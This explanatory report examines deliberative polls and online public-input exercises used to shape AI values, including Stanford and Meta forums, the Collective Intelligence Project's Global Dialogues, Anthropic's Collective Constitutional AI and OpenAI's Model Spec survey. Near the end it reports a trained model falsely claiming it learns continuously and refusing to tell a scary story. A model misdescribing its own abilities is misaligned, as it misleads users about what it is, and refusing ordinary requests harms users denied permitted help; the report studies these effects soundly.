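Political theorists have long worried about deference. Lynn Sanders argued in the 1990s that men, the rich and the educated would impose their views in discussions, as they sometimes do on juries. Nancy Fraser thought people could not set inequality aside during a meeting while it persisted in the society around them. Macartan Humphreys and two colleagues found evidence for this concern in Africa. In discussions of oil money in São Tomé and Príncipe, the discussion leaders largely determined what groups concluded. Fishkin and colleagues point out that those leaders were free to argue for their own opinions and that the participants had volunteered.

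In Uganda and Ghana, the researchers checked whether each group moved towards the views its more privileged members held at the start. If those members had no influence, this should happen about half the time.

| Groups moved towards the starting view of | Bududa | Butaleja | Tamale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 21% | 25% | 43% |
| More educated people | 24% | 42% | 54% |
| Older people | 47% | 53% | 51% |

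None of these figures is evidence of domination. But 21% is so far below half that it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps the men in Bududa began with lower ratings than the women, so that a general rise in ratings counted as movement away from the men's position. In that case the test would have missed any influence the men had.

Fishkin and colleagues also checked for group polarisation, the tendency of people who already lean one way to talk one another into a more extreme position. In a study of discussion groups in Colorado, groups became more extreme 80% of the time in liberal Boulder and 93% of the time in conservative Colorado Springs. In Uganda the figures were 54% and 51%, which is close to chance.

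Tanzania offers a stronger test because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, so only chance made some groups start with more supporters of a policy than others. Sandefur and colleagues found no sign that people shifted towards the initial views of their group, or towards those of its men or its richer or more educated members. These estimates are imprecise, though. For cash payments, the results are compatible with an individual's answer moving by anything from −0.3 to +0.6 points for every point by which the rest of the group started higher. The test for facilitators' influence is much more precise and rules out an influence anywhere near as large as leaders had in São Tomé.

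All these tests measure whose opinions prevailed, not who talked, and neither the Ugandan nor the Ghanaian article counts how often women or people without schooling spoke. Someone who stays silent for two days still contributes two sets of survey answers, but the transcript doesn't include her reasons. For people who do not write, those reasons may be the most valuable thing a Deliberative Poll can collect.

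### Online forums for technology companies

Stanford has since moved much of this work online, often in partnership with Meta. Participants join a video call in groups of about ten, and software replaces the moderator. It manages the queue of speakers, prompts people who haven't spoken, intervenes when someone is abusive and leads the group through the arguments. The other steps are the same. Participants need a suitable device and a connection good enough for hours of video, which excludes the 2.2 billion people who are offline and many others who have only a cheap phone.

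The first of these forums, in 2022, was also the largest. More than 6,300 people from 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in virtual reality, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*.

For the second forum, in October 2023, Meta chose Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and asked participants how AI chatbots should behave. According to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), the polling company YouGov surveyed more than 16,000 members of its opt-in panels, and about a third were interested in joining. The organisers invited 3,974 of them, and 1,545 took part, in Portuguese, German, Spanish or English. Another 1,108 people who had expressed interest formed control groups and completed both surveys.

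It was much harder to keep people in this forum than in the African polls:

| Poll | Invited | Took part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bududa | 210 | 201 | 96% |
| Butaleja | 232 | 217 | 94% |
| Tamale | 243 | 208 | 86% |
| Tanzania | 401 | 370 | 92% |
| Four countries online | 3,974 | 1,545 | 39% |

The gap is wider than the table suggests, because the online invitations went only to people who had already said they were interested. Participants made up 9.4% of those who took the first survey. In the control groups, 74% stayed to the end, since they only had to fill in a second questionnaire. People who will give up a weekend to talk about chatbots probably differ from people who will answer a few questions, which weakens the comparison between participants and controls. Sandefur and colleagues avoided this problem in Tanzania by counting everyone they had invited, including the 31 who never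 came.

Only 26 of the 336 Brazilian participants and about four of the 414 Spaniards had no more than primary schooling. Around 60% of participants in each country had already used ChatGPT or something like it, less than a year after its release, which suggests an unusual interest in technology. Chang and colleagues nevertheless call the participants highly representative of the four countries. YouGov weighted the answers by age, sex and education, but weighting can't add the views of people who didn't take part.

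After the discussions, more people in every country thought AI had a positive impact. The share rose from 65.8% to 74.6% in Spain, from 77.6% to 81.7% in Brazil and from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States. Agreement that chatbots would make people less lonely increased by 10.6 points in Spain but hardly at all in Brazil. People who had never used a chatbot began with more cautious views than those who had, but the two groups' views generally moved closer together.

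Participants in a later forum discussed how AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, should interact with people and how proactive they should be. A national poll in India covered similar topics. Serban reports in *Deliberating AI in India* that 1,068 people took the first survey, 570 entered the treatment and control groups, and 271 completed the survey after deliberation. Approval for letting users choose and update what an AI remembers about them rose by 17.9%, the largest increase. Support for letting AI agents act on their own fell where the agents were not open about what they were doing. About three-quarters of the original respondents did not complete the final survey, so it would be risky to treat these figures as public opinion in India.

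In November 2025, Meta joined Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash in a forum on AI agents with 503 people from India and the United States. The Collective Intelligence Project, which runs its own worldwide online dialogues, helped check the briefings. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's announcement, *People Shaping AI*, participants welcomed agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They became more open to those uses if the agent had to ask for approval before finalising anything. They also wanted agents to ask about a user's cultural norms instead of guessing. The announcement gives no percentages, so it doesn't show how far opinions moved.

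The most recent findings come from two national forums, in which 300 Americans and 250 Indians discussed AI wearables such as smart glasses. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports that participants in both countries strongly supported giving users control over when a device records. Americans preferred to leave the rules for public places to individuals, whereas Indians slightly preferred to leave them to the government. This difference is useful to know because a chatbot trained mostly on American writing could easily default to the American answer. But the Indian result comes from 250 people who could join a video call, and it may not hold for those who couldn't.

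It is unclear whether any of this has changed a product. Before the 2025 forum, its organisers promised the companies a better idea of what users want and greater public trust. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, an account of the results updated in March 2026, calls public consultation an important step but does not name anything the company has built, altered or dropped as a result.

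### Does deliberation change the values it is meant to measure?

The most serious objection to the method is that it changes the opinions it is meant to measure. A poor farmer who has watched a film and spent two days with economists in Dar es Salaam is no longer typical of the people she was chosen to represent, because her neighbours still think what she thought the week before. Sandefur and colleagues found no sign that participants changed the minds of others in their villages when they got home. The scripts and expert answers also come from people who write, so participants may give up an opinion that is rare in writing for one that is already common there, which would make the poll less useful for filling gaps in the written record.

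Chirawurah and colleagues reply that a Deliberative Poll is meant to show what people would think if they had a good opportunity to consider the issue, not what they think now. They argue that first answers often reflect headlines or very little thought. They also cite the economist Amartya Sen, who held that we cannot in general treat preferences as given, independently of public discussion. People do form many of their values by arguing with relatives and neighbours, and an interview alone with a stranger isn't obviously a more natural way to discover them.

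How persuasive this reply is depends on what changed. When people in Butaleja switched from text messages to sirens, they presumably had wanted to hear about a flood in time all along. They were like Fred in Yudkowsky's example, who asks for the wrong box because he is mistaken about where the diamond is, so their later answer is better evidence of what they value. The Tanzanian results on cash payments are harder to interpret this way. Participants may have learned that such payments are difficult to administer, or they may have come to share a richer person's doubts about how the poor would spend the money. Only the second would be a change in values, and the ratings don't show which happened.

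Answers that stay the same are also informative. Economists have traditionally advised countries with new gas or oil to save much of the revenue. Tanzanians began by wanting to spend it, and they still did after the film, the experts and two days of discussion, so their preference is hard to dismiss as ignorance. An ordinary survey would have recorded the same opinion, but a sceptical official could have said that people would change their minds once someone explained the issue.

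A deliberative poll always records answers before and after discussion, so both sets can be kept. The first is the right one for describing what a population thinks today, and the second for predicting what it might accept after hearing the arguments.

However, the second set is only as good as the briefing. A control group can show that an event changed people's minds, but not that it did so fairly. In Meta's 2023 forum, opinion of AI improved in all four countries. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, a page from the centre that houses Fishkin's lab, describes a controlled Deliberative Poll on using AI in decisions about refugees, welfare and parole, in which participants also became more supportive as they learned more. The facts may be reassuring, or the materials may have made AI look better than it is. Organisers could test this by having critics of AI write the briefing for a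 randomly chosen half of the groups and supporters write it for the rest. If both halves ended up with similar opinions, it would be much easier to believe that the participants had made up their own minds.

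## Global Dialogues: repeated online rounds in about 70 countries

Most of Stanford's online forums covered only a few countries and took hours of each participant's time. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit that works on public input into AI, runs Global Dialogues, which take less time and cover many more countries. CIP held a round about every two months during 2025, each time asking roughly 1,000 people in 50 to 70 countries about AI. Participants write answers in their own words and vote on one another's, so the results include reasons as well as choices.

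### How a round works

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) picks a topic and drafts the questions, repeating some of them to track opinion over time. Its description of the scheme, *Global Dialogues*, invites AI companies, governments and charities to submit others. Before round 9, on AI and democracy, CIP also held an "expert assembly" of people who work in that field, who helped shape the questions.

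The opt-in panel Prolific recruits the participants. According to its own account, *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development* (Banks, 2025), it gives each region a quota in proportion to its population. If 8.5% of the world's people live in South-East Asia, 8.5% of the participants should come from there. Where Prolific has plenty of members, it also balances the sample by sex and country. Elsewhere, anyone in the region can take a place until the places run out. This makes a round possible where Prolific has few members, as the PLURAL team found it does in Malaysia and Zimbabwe. But a region's quota can be full while most of its countries have nobody in the sample.

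Participants then spend about half an hour on Remesh, an online platform that the United Nations also uses for peacebuilding. The questions come in seven languages, and software translates each answer for speakers of the other languages. At each open question, a participant types an answer, reads some of the other participants' answers, marks whether they agree with each, and chooses between pairs of them (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023, *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*).

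Half an hour of typing and voting is more like a survey than like two days of argument in a Ugandan village, though CIP calls it deliberation. Participants must also be able to read and write, which they would not need for a face-to-face interview.

The Collective Intelligence Project publishes the data for anyone to use. According to its *Global Dialogues Challenge*, more than 500 people from 30 countries entered a contest to build something with the data, and they produced games, films and research papers.

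The number of participants is less clear. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI*, a review of 2025, reports six dialogues with over 10,000 participants, while its *How the World Lives with AI* reports seven rounds with more than 6,000. The published sizes of the first seven rounds add up to 7,522, and even all nine rounds total only 9,529, so the figure of 10,000 is either a mistake or a count of something else.

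### What people said in round 9

Round 9 had 1,103 participants in 69 countries, and the Collective Intelligence Project reported the findings in August 2026. When asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, 49.7% of participants chose to decide for themselves with an AI helping them understand the issues. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide for them, and 8.4% wanted another person to.

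Most participants said AI should never set a criminal sentence (70.6%) or decide the rules everyone lives under (65.8%), even if it decided more accurately than humans. They were much keener on AI as a source of information, and 77.2% said that a personal report from an AI, explaining what a local decision would mean for their household, would encourage them to get involved in making it. This figure measures intent, and people often overestimate how public-spirited they will be. In addition, 48.7% said one of the main things stopping them from having a say was that their view would change nothing, which a better report would not fix.

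The open answers help explain these choices. One participant argued that people should make the decisions because "we humans are the ones affected" and the AI is not. At least 45% of every demographic group CIP measured agreed. Unlike in PLURAL, a participant supplied the reason, and others could say whether they shared it.

Repeating a question gives some protection against a freak result. In round 9, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives, close to the 37% and 38% CIP had reported earlier. CIP's review of 2025, however, gave 58%. Banks reports that 58% trust their AI chatbot, so the review probably used the figure from that question by mistake.

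### How agreement across groups is calculated

No participant can read and vote on all 1,103 answers. A complete set for one question would be about 1.2 million votes, and if each person voted on 20 answers, participants would supply fewer than 2% of them. Software estimates the rest from patterns in the votes. If two people have agreed about most of the answers they both saw, it predicts that one will like an answer the other liked. Remesh describes its "percent agree" score as an estimate of how many participants would agree with a response.

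The next step is to work out the percentage in each demographic group and take the lowest. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, give the formula for a Remesh project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, and CIP reports its results in the same form. If a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with statement s, the score is:

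a_min(s) = the smallest value of a(s, G) across all the groups

This scoring separated two answers that each had 55% support overall in an American dialogue about how AI should handle disputed questions on vaccines. One answer was that the AI should give all the available information and refer people to the Centers for Disease Control, a US government agency. Its support ranged from 46% among the youngest participants to 63% among the oldest, so it scored 46%. The other was that the AI should explain that there was a debate and set out the arguments. It ranked higher because its lowest support was 51%, among people who were not religious.

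A statement can rank highly without majority support. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) criticises this way of choosing statements because it can label one as representative of the whole group when it plainly isn't. An answer with 46% support in every group would beat one with 90% support in most groups and 45% in one small group, even though most people do not support the winner.

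The 45% figure from round 9 could therefore belong to an answer that most people disagreed with. It could also belong to a fairly popular one, because chance pulls the lowest figure down. If 55% of people in every group really agree and the organisers survey 20 groups of 50 people each, the lowest group will typically come out at around 42%. CIP could show which is true by reporting the overall percentage beside the minimum.

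The estimated votes add another uncertainty, probably greatest for people with unusual opinions, since the software has few similar voters to learn from. In the peacebuilding project, Konya and colleagues allowed for the software having wrongly predicted low agreement in some group, and used another ranking method alongside the minimum. They also asked participants to vote directly on the final statements, all of which had at least 84% support on every side.

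### Measuring how well a sample matches the world

CIP describes Global Dialogues as "the world's most representative signal" of what people want from AI. Unusually, it also publishes a measure that others can use to check this claim. *The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) compares a sample's make-up with that of the world's population. Hadfield works for CIP and Konya for Remesh, so they are assessing their own project, though they do not rate it generously.

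The formula is:

GRI = 1 − ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is a group's share of the sample, qᵢ is its share of the population, and Σ means adding up the differences for all groups. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means the sample and the population have no groups in common.

Imagine a world with three groups:

| Group | Share of population | Share of sample | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| City-dwellers under 35 | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
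| Older city-dwellers | 35% | 30% | 5 points |
| Villagers | 45% | 10% | 35 points |

The differences add up to 80 points. Half of that is 40 points, or 0.4, so the score is 0.6. This score means the organisers would have to give 40% of the places in the sample to people from other groups to make it match.

The score depends heavily on how finely one divides the population. Global Dialogues gets about 0.99 for gender alone, because half the participants are women. But a sample can have the right number of women and the right number of Indians while including no elderly Indian women. Hadfield and Konya therefore also score combinations of characteristics. Their results for the first seven rounds, with those for round 8 from the Collective Intelligence Project's website, are:

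| Round | Participants | Country | Country, gender and age | Country and religion | Country and urban or rural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,280 | 0.590 | 0.337 | 0.482 | 0.424 |
| 2 | 1,105 | 0.573 | 0.329 | 0.488 | 0.394 |
| 3 | 971 | 0.618 | 0.348 | 0.514 | 0.435 |
| 4 | 1,050 | 0.639 | 0.361 | 0.535 | 0.453 |
| 5 | 1,057 | 0.592 | 0.347 | 0.499 | 0.414 |
| 6 | 1,037 | 0.587 | 0.341 | 0.495 | 0.406 |
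| 7 | 1,022 | 0.576 | 0.330 | 0.478 | 0.396 |
| 8 | 904 | 0.581 | 0.296 | 0.496 | 0.402 |

Hadfield and Konya label any score below 0.4 "poor", and every round scores below that for country, gender and age combined. The small differences between rounds mean little, because an older edition of the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Representativeness Index* gave round 1 a score of 0.293 instead of 0.337, a bigger change than the gap between most rounds.

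A low score is partly unavoidable because 1,000 people cannot fill all 2,699 combinations of country, gender and age group. Hadfield and Konya calculate that even an ideal sample of that size would score only 0.792, so Global Dialogues achieves about 43% of the maximum. The World Values Survey scores lower, averaging 0.195 over seven waves, because each wave covers fewer countries. This measure gives some support to CIP's claim to be more representative than other global surveys.

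The ranking reverses for the characteristics most relevant to who is missing from the written record. The World Values Survey scores 0.85 for urban-rural balance and 0.83 for age, while Global Dialogues scores 0.63 and 0.71. Because urban-rural balance has only two categories, its index is 1 minus the error in either category's share, so 0.63 means that the share of city-dwellers in Global Dialogues is about 37 percentage points too high.

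An error that large can distort the findings. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that 53% of urban participants in round 6 used AI every day, compared with 38% of rural ones. An urban share 37 points too high would by itself raise the overall rate of daily use by five to six points (0.37 × 15). The true distortion is probably greater, because villagers who belong to Prolific are likely to use AI more than their neighbours.

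The index cannot detect that last problem because it takes no account of schooling, literacy or internet access. A sample made up entirely of literate people with good internet access could still get a perfect score. Hadfield and Konya themselves warn that a high score does not prevent bias if participants differ from others in their demographic group. Raising the score would make the Global Dialogues sample look more like the world's population, but would not necessarily bring in anyone who leaves no writing behind.

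### Sixteen people per country

CIP is more cautious in its notes on round 9 than in its review of 2025. It calls the round a structured dialogue, "not a nationally representative opinion poll", and says it did not aim for precise results for individual countries. It adds that all participants had reliable internet access, that they tended to be urban and digitally engaged, and that 67% were under 35.

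The 1,103 participants came from 69 countries, an average of 16 per country, though many countries will have fewer because the quotas favour populous regions. If eight of 16 people agree with something, the true share in their country could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 75%, even if CIP had chosen them at random. Sixteen people can show that an opinion exists in a country and give some of the arguments for it, but they can't show how common it is.

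Larger areas allow somewhat firmer conclusions. A region with 8.5% of the places would have 94 participants and a margin of error of about 10 points. Researchers could be reasonably confident that two such regions differed if their results were more than 14 points apart. They could also combine rounds for questions that CIP asks every time. A country with 16 new participants in each of nine rounds would supply 144 answers, which reduces the margin to about 8 points. Neither approach corrects for the fact that the participants volunteered.

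Researchers can also reweight the answers by country, gender and age, but this makes the results less precise because a few people's answers then represent millions. Hadfield and Konya estimate that a typical round, once reweighted, is as informative as a random sample of 189 people. The margin of error for the whole sample grows from about 3 percentage points to 7.

### Who has used the results

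CIP's review of 2025 says that Meta, Cohere, Taiwan's digital ministry and the British and American AI safety institutes used the findings to test their assumptions and decide what to evaluate. It also says that governments in Asia, Europe and Africa drew on the findings in advisory reports and plans for buying AI. The review doesn't name a model or policy that changed as a result.

CIP developed round 6 with the organisers of Stanford's 2025 forum on AI agents and passed on its findings. One was that about eight in ten participants preferred an agent that asks permission before acting in high-stakes situations, even if this makes it slower. OpenAI hosted the event where the winners of the data contest were announced; one of its researchers moderated and another was among the judges. This shows that people at the company know about the data, but not that they have used it to train or steer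 a model.

CIP uses the answers to test "digital twins", language models that people use to simulate how a particular group would respond. Zarinah Agnew, its research director, describes the dialogues as "ground truth" for checking a model's predictions of each group's answers. This is a sensible way to catch a model that relies on stereotypes about young, connected Kenyans or Indonesians. But a model could pass the test by predicting what Prolific's members think and still be wrong about people in the same countries who have never been online.

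## Rules for AI written from public input

Stanford's forums and Global Dialogues gave AI companies reports of what people think, but outsiders can rarely tell what the companies did with those reports. A few companies have tried to turn public answers directly into rules for their models. In the best documented case, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, and the Collective Intelligence Project had about a thousand Americans write and vote on principles for a chatbot in 2023. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting principles.

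Anthropic was already using its own constitution. In its training method, *Constitutional AI*, a model produces two responses to a prompt, and a second model decides which better fits one of the written principles. These decisions serve as training data. Anthropic's employees had compiled the 58 principles, drawing on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and other outside documents. Anthropic acknowledged in its post about the experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, that this gave it an outsized role in selecting Claude's values.

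### A sample that already knew about AI

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 US adults and matched them to the population by age, gender, income and region. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the experiment, reports that they could not be matched by race because PureSpectrum's tools did not track it.

The organisers used two screening questions to invite only people who had discussed generative AI or ChatGPT with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. In pilot studies without this screening, confused participants submitted text unrelated to chatbots, including a ramble about somebody going on vacation.

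Huang and colleagues assumed that the screen would not distort the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But many people who have heard of something have not read about it and then talked about it at home. Americans who follow technology news are also among the people whose opinions are easiest to find in writing, so the screen removed many of the people the organisers could have learned most from.

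The organisers in Tamale taught participants about the subject first, but their poll lasted two days, whereas this was a short online task. For communities with little experience of AI, Huang and colleagues recommend more teaching, more time for deliberation and a process adapted to local language and customs.

### Seed statements and moderation

Participants voted on Polis, an open-source platform where people mark short statements "agree", "disagree" or "pass" and can add statements for others to vote on. Each person had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement, and could finish after 40. Together they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. That comes to about 38 votes each, so most people probably did little more than the task required. (The published average of 34 may be the number of votes per statement.)

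Before opening the vote, the organisers wrote and added 21 *seed statements* to show participants what a usable statement looked like. In pilots without seeds, people had often proposed things a constitution could not cover. The seeds included opposing views, such as one that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty first. The organisers based seven seeds on principles from Anthropic's own constitution.

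Huang and colleagues think the seeds probably made no material difference, because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. But nine of the 21 seeds appear in the final constitution, either almost word for word or merged with similar statements from participants, which gives some reason to doubt this. Five of those nine came from Anthropic's constitution. One of the five says that the AI should respect the human rights to freedom, equality and fair treatment. Anthropic cites the resulting principle as an example of overlap between the public's constitution and its own, but the organisers had based the statement on Anthropic's version. Participants could have voted it down, so its inclusion shows that they approved of it, but not that any of them would have proposed it.

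The Collective Intelligence Project then moderated the statements using criteria set in advance. It removed duplicates, nonsense, insults, irrelevant statements and requests that the training method could not meet, which left 275, about a quarter of the total. One of the removed requests was for the AI to report illegal activity, which a chatbot in 2023 had no means of doing. An AI agent with access to email could do it now, so the same request would today be a serious proposal about how AI should behave.

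### How Polis measures agreement across groups

Polis groups participants by how they vote, without using their age, income or other characteristics. It converts each person's votes to a position on a two-dimensional map, where people who vote alike are close together, and then divides the map into clusters. In this case it found two groups, A with 708 people and B with 386.

Those group sizes add up to 1,094, which is 92 more than the 1,002 participants. Huang and colleagues print both figures without explaining the difference. According to Anthropic, the group sizes come from the raw data, before the researchers removed invalid participants and comments.

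The researchers ranked the statements by *group-aware consensus* (GAC), which multiplies together the agreement in each group:

GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

Each P is the estimated probability that a randomly chosen member of the group would agree with statement s. More groups would add more terms to multiply. A score of 1 means everybody agrees, and a score of 0 means nobody in at least one group does. The scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. The lowest score among the statements included in the constitution was 0.723.

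The table shows how four imaginary statements would have fared. Overall support takes account of the sizes of the two groups.

| Agree in group A | Agree in group B | Overall support | GAC | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 86% | 0.720 | No |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.740 | Yes |
| 100% | 72% | 90% | 0.720 | No |
| 95% | 77% | 89% | 0.732 | Yes |

The first and second statements have the same overall support, but the first just misses the cut-off and the second passes. The third has the most support of all but fails because over a quarter of the smaller group did not agree with it. This is intended, as the formula is designed to stop a large group from outvoting a small one. The Global Dialogues method has the same purpose, but it uses only the lowest percentage in any group and ignores how strongly the other groups agree.

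Polis protects only the minorities it detects. Suppose 107 of the 1,094 people reject a statement that everybody else supports. If all of them belong to group B, agreement in that group falls to about 72% and the statement fails. If they are spread evenly across both groups, agreement is about 90% in each, the score is 0.81 and the statement passes easily. A religious or cultural minority that votes like its neighbours on most questions would not form its own cluster, so Polis would not protect it on the one question where it disagreed.

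The votes are also too few to support a cut-off with three decimal places. Even if all 38,252 votes had gone to the 275 surviving statements, each would have received about 139 on average, with about 49 from the smaller group. An estimate of 80% based on 49 votes has a margin of error of about 11 points, so chance probably determined whether many statements near the cut-off passed it.

### The 95-idea limit

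The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's 58 principles. They then took public statements in order of score, starting with the highest, until they had collected 95 different ideas. The last statement scored 0.723, which became the cut-off, so the cut-off does not reflect a judgement about how much support a principle ought to have.

Huang and colleagues wanted the two constitutions to be similar in length because they did not know how well training would work with a much longer one, and because similar documents would make the two models easier to compare. These are good reasons for an experiment, but matching the lengths meant that the number of ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution determined how many of the public's ideas were included. The researchers considered keeping every statement and giving the popular ones more influence in training, which would have avoided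 this problem.

They then merged statements with nearly the same meaning. For instance, they reduced participants' ten versions of a demand for objectivity or balance to four principles. Merging stopped an idea from gaining weight just because many people had submitted it without seeing one another's statements, but it also discarded evidence of how much people cared about the idea. Anthropic says it is not sure merging was the right choice.

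The last step was to rewrite each statement as an instruction to the grader. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Anthropic (2023) published the finished document, which contains 75 principles, alongside its own.

Some of the 75 principles are so vague that the grader has to supply most of their meaning. It must choose the response with "the most good qualities" under one principle, and the most "worthwhile" or "acceptable" response under others. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) objects that applying such a principle is itself a value judgement, so the public loses some of its power to set the norms. The grader's idea of a good quality comes from its earlier training, much of it on the written record that public input was supposed to supplement.

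Precise rules would leave the grader less discretion, but *Chain of Alignment* also describes a difficulty with asking the public to vote on them. A person's vote for a detailed rule reflects both what they want to happen and what they predict the rule will do. If the prediction is wrong, the vote is a poor guide to their values, as with the early support for text-message flood warnings in Butaleja.

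### How the public's list differed from Anthropic's

The two constitutions share about half their concepts. The public's principles put more weight on objectivity and on presenting all sides of a question, and they more often describe what the AI should do than what it should avoid. They also include a principle that the AI should be accessible to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's list lacks.

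Anthropic's constitution, in turn, has four principles about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or less industrialised societies. The public's has none, although one principle calls for acceptance of people of all races, religions and economic backgrounds. The organisers had included seed statements about respecting non-Western perspectives, giving priority to marginalised communities and putting right historical injustices, but none of these reached the final list. Public input from one rich country therefore produced a constitution that contains less about people elsewhere than the one it was meant to improve on.

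Huang and colleagues were struck by how much participants agreed. They measured a statement's polarisation as 1 minus the gap between the shares agreeing and disagreeing. The median score was 0.25, which is what a statement with 80% agreement and 5% disagreement would score. They suggest that public participation in AI could avoid partisan divisions.

People easily agree that a chatbot should be honest, kind and helpful. They disagree more when they have to give up one good thing for another, which the process never required. Neither of the two seed statements that set the common good against individual liberty won support across the groups. Some principles in the final list still conflict. One favours the response most likely to go along with a conversation "without filter", and another forbids advice on breaking the law. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve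 such conflicts.

### What the public's rules did to the model

Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. Huang and colleagues compared these models, which they call Public and Standard, with each other and with Claude Instant 1.2, a commercial model of the same size.

| Test | Public | Standard | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU), correct answers | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
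| School mathematics (GSM8K), correct answers | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness, Elo points | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness, Elo points | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

The public's principles did not measurably reduce the model's knowledge or mathematical ability. The last two rows come from people who chatted with two models at once and chose the response they preferred. Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, summarise those choices, and a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues describe the difference in the last row as only just significant, while Anthropic reports no significant difference. Huang and colleagues' paper also labels the row "harmfulness" in one place and discusses it as harmlessness in another, so the safest conclusion is that people barely noticed any difference.

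The clearest improvement was on BBQ, a test of social bias. It gives the model too little information to answer a question, then checks whether the model relies on a stereotype. If the test describes an old man and a young man in a phone shop and asks which one needed help, the right answer is that nobody can tell. The Public model showed less bias than the Standard one in all nine areas tested, and less than Claude Instant in six. The largest reductions were for disability and physical appearance. Anthropic calls the overall difference clear but small. The researchers published these scores only as a chart.

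The request for accessibility may explain the result for disability, as Huang and colleagues suggest. Another possible explanation applies to all nine areas. The public's list includes rules that favour objectivity and rules against giving information the model isn't confident about, and a model that more readily answers that it cannot tell will do well on this test.

OpinionQA compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of Americans of different political leanings. Both models were slightly closer to liberals than to conservatives, and the new constitution did not measurably change that balance. The Public model was trained on rules chosen by Americans, yet its answers resembled those of every political group less than the Standard model's did, by 2 to 3 percentage points.

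Huang and colleagues attribute this to the Public model declining more often to give an opinion. If they are right, the model did what participants had asked for, which was to be impartial rather than share their politics. This matters for learning human values from such an exercise, because what people want from a machine can differ from what they value in their own lives. Someone with strong views on abortion may still prefer a chatbot that gives no opinion on it, and a constitution would record only that preference.

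The researchers could not directly test whether a model followed its constitution, so they wrote prompts that might expose differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained why it was not, while the Standard model replied that it had no view. The Public model refused to tell a very scary story about death, apparently because one of its principles favours the least scary response.

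Another answer shows how a participant's meaning can get lost in training. One public principle favours the response that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model replied that it was designed to learn and improve continuously and became smarter the more data it saw. The Standard model correctly said that its knowledge did not change with new experiences. The participant presumably wanted an AI that gets better over time, but the grader could reward only the wording of a response, so the training encouraged the model to claim that it was improving.

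Anthropic used the same training prompts for both models, which it now considers a likely mistake because some public principles may have had no relevant prompts. Early versions of both models responded to "hey" by apologising for harmful behaviour, until the researchers reduced the weight given to harmlessness. Participants had no say in choices like these, which can affect a model's behaviour as much as the principles do.

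### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a long public document that sets out how ChatGPT and the company's other models should behave. OpenAI first ran pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that these studies led to some modifications but did not yet reflect broad perspectives. *Collective alignment* (2025) gives the results of a more developed exercise that followed in August 2025.

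OpenAI showed people examples instead of asking them to write principles. About 1,000 participants each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the right behaviour is a matter of opinion. For each prompt they saw four responses, one from the model GPT-4o and three that OpenAI generated to cover a range of realistic views. They ranked the four, explained their ranking and wrote criteria for a good answer. This avoids the vagueness of "good qualities" because people judge specific responses, but they can rank only the ones OpenAI chose to show them.

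OpenAI then checked whether the participants' choices matched its own rules. It gave the Model Spec to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same responses according to the document. On average, people agreed with this *Model Spec Ranker* about 80% of the time. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, so if the figure refers to pairs, a participant and the ranker would typically put about five of the six in the same order, compared with three for two random rankings.

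Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. It was lower on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Societies differ most about what people may say on these subjects, so the average agreement of 80% probably makes the Model Spec look less contentious than it is.

The ranker's training also makes the figure harder to interpret. OpenAI points out that the ranker had previously learned from data on human preferences, which probably influences how it reads the Model Spec. Where the document is vague, the ranker may choose the response that people tend to like. That would count as agreement between the public and the rules even though the rules had not settled the matter.

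### From rankings to changes in the rules

OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Model Spec and kept those that brought the ranker's choices closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed, but the automated method missed, that people would want a chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. However, OpenAI would like to consult many more people, and one person cannot read the explanations of a million participants.

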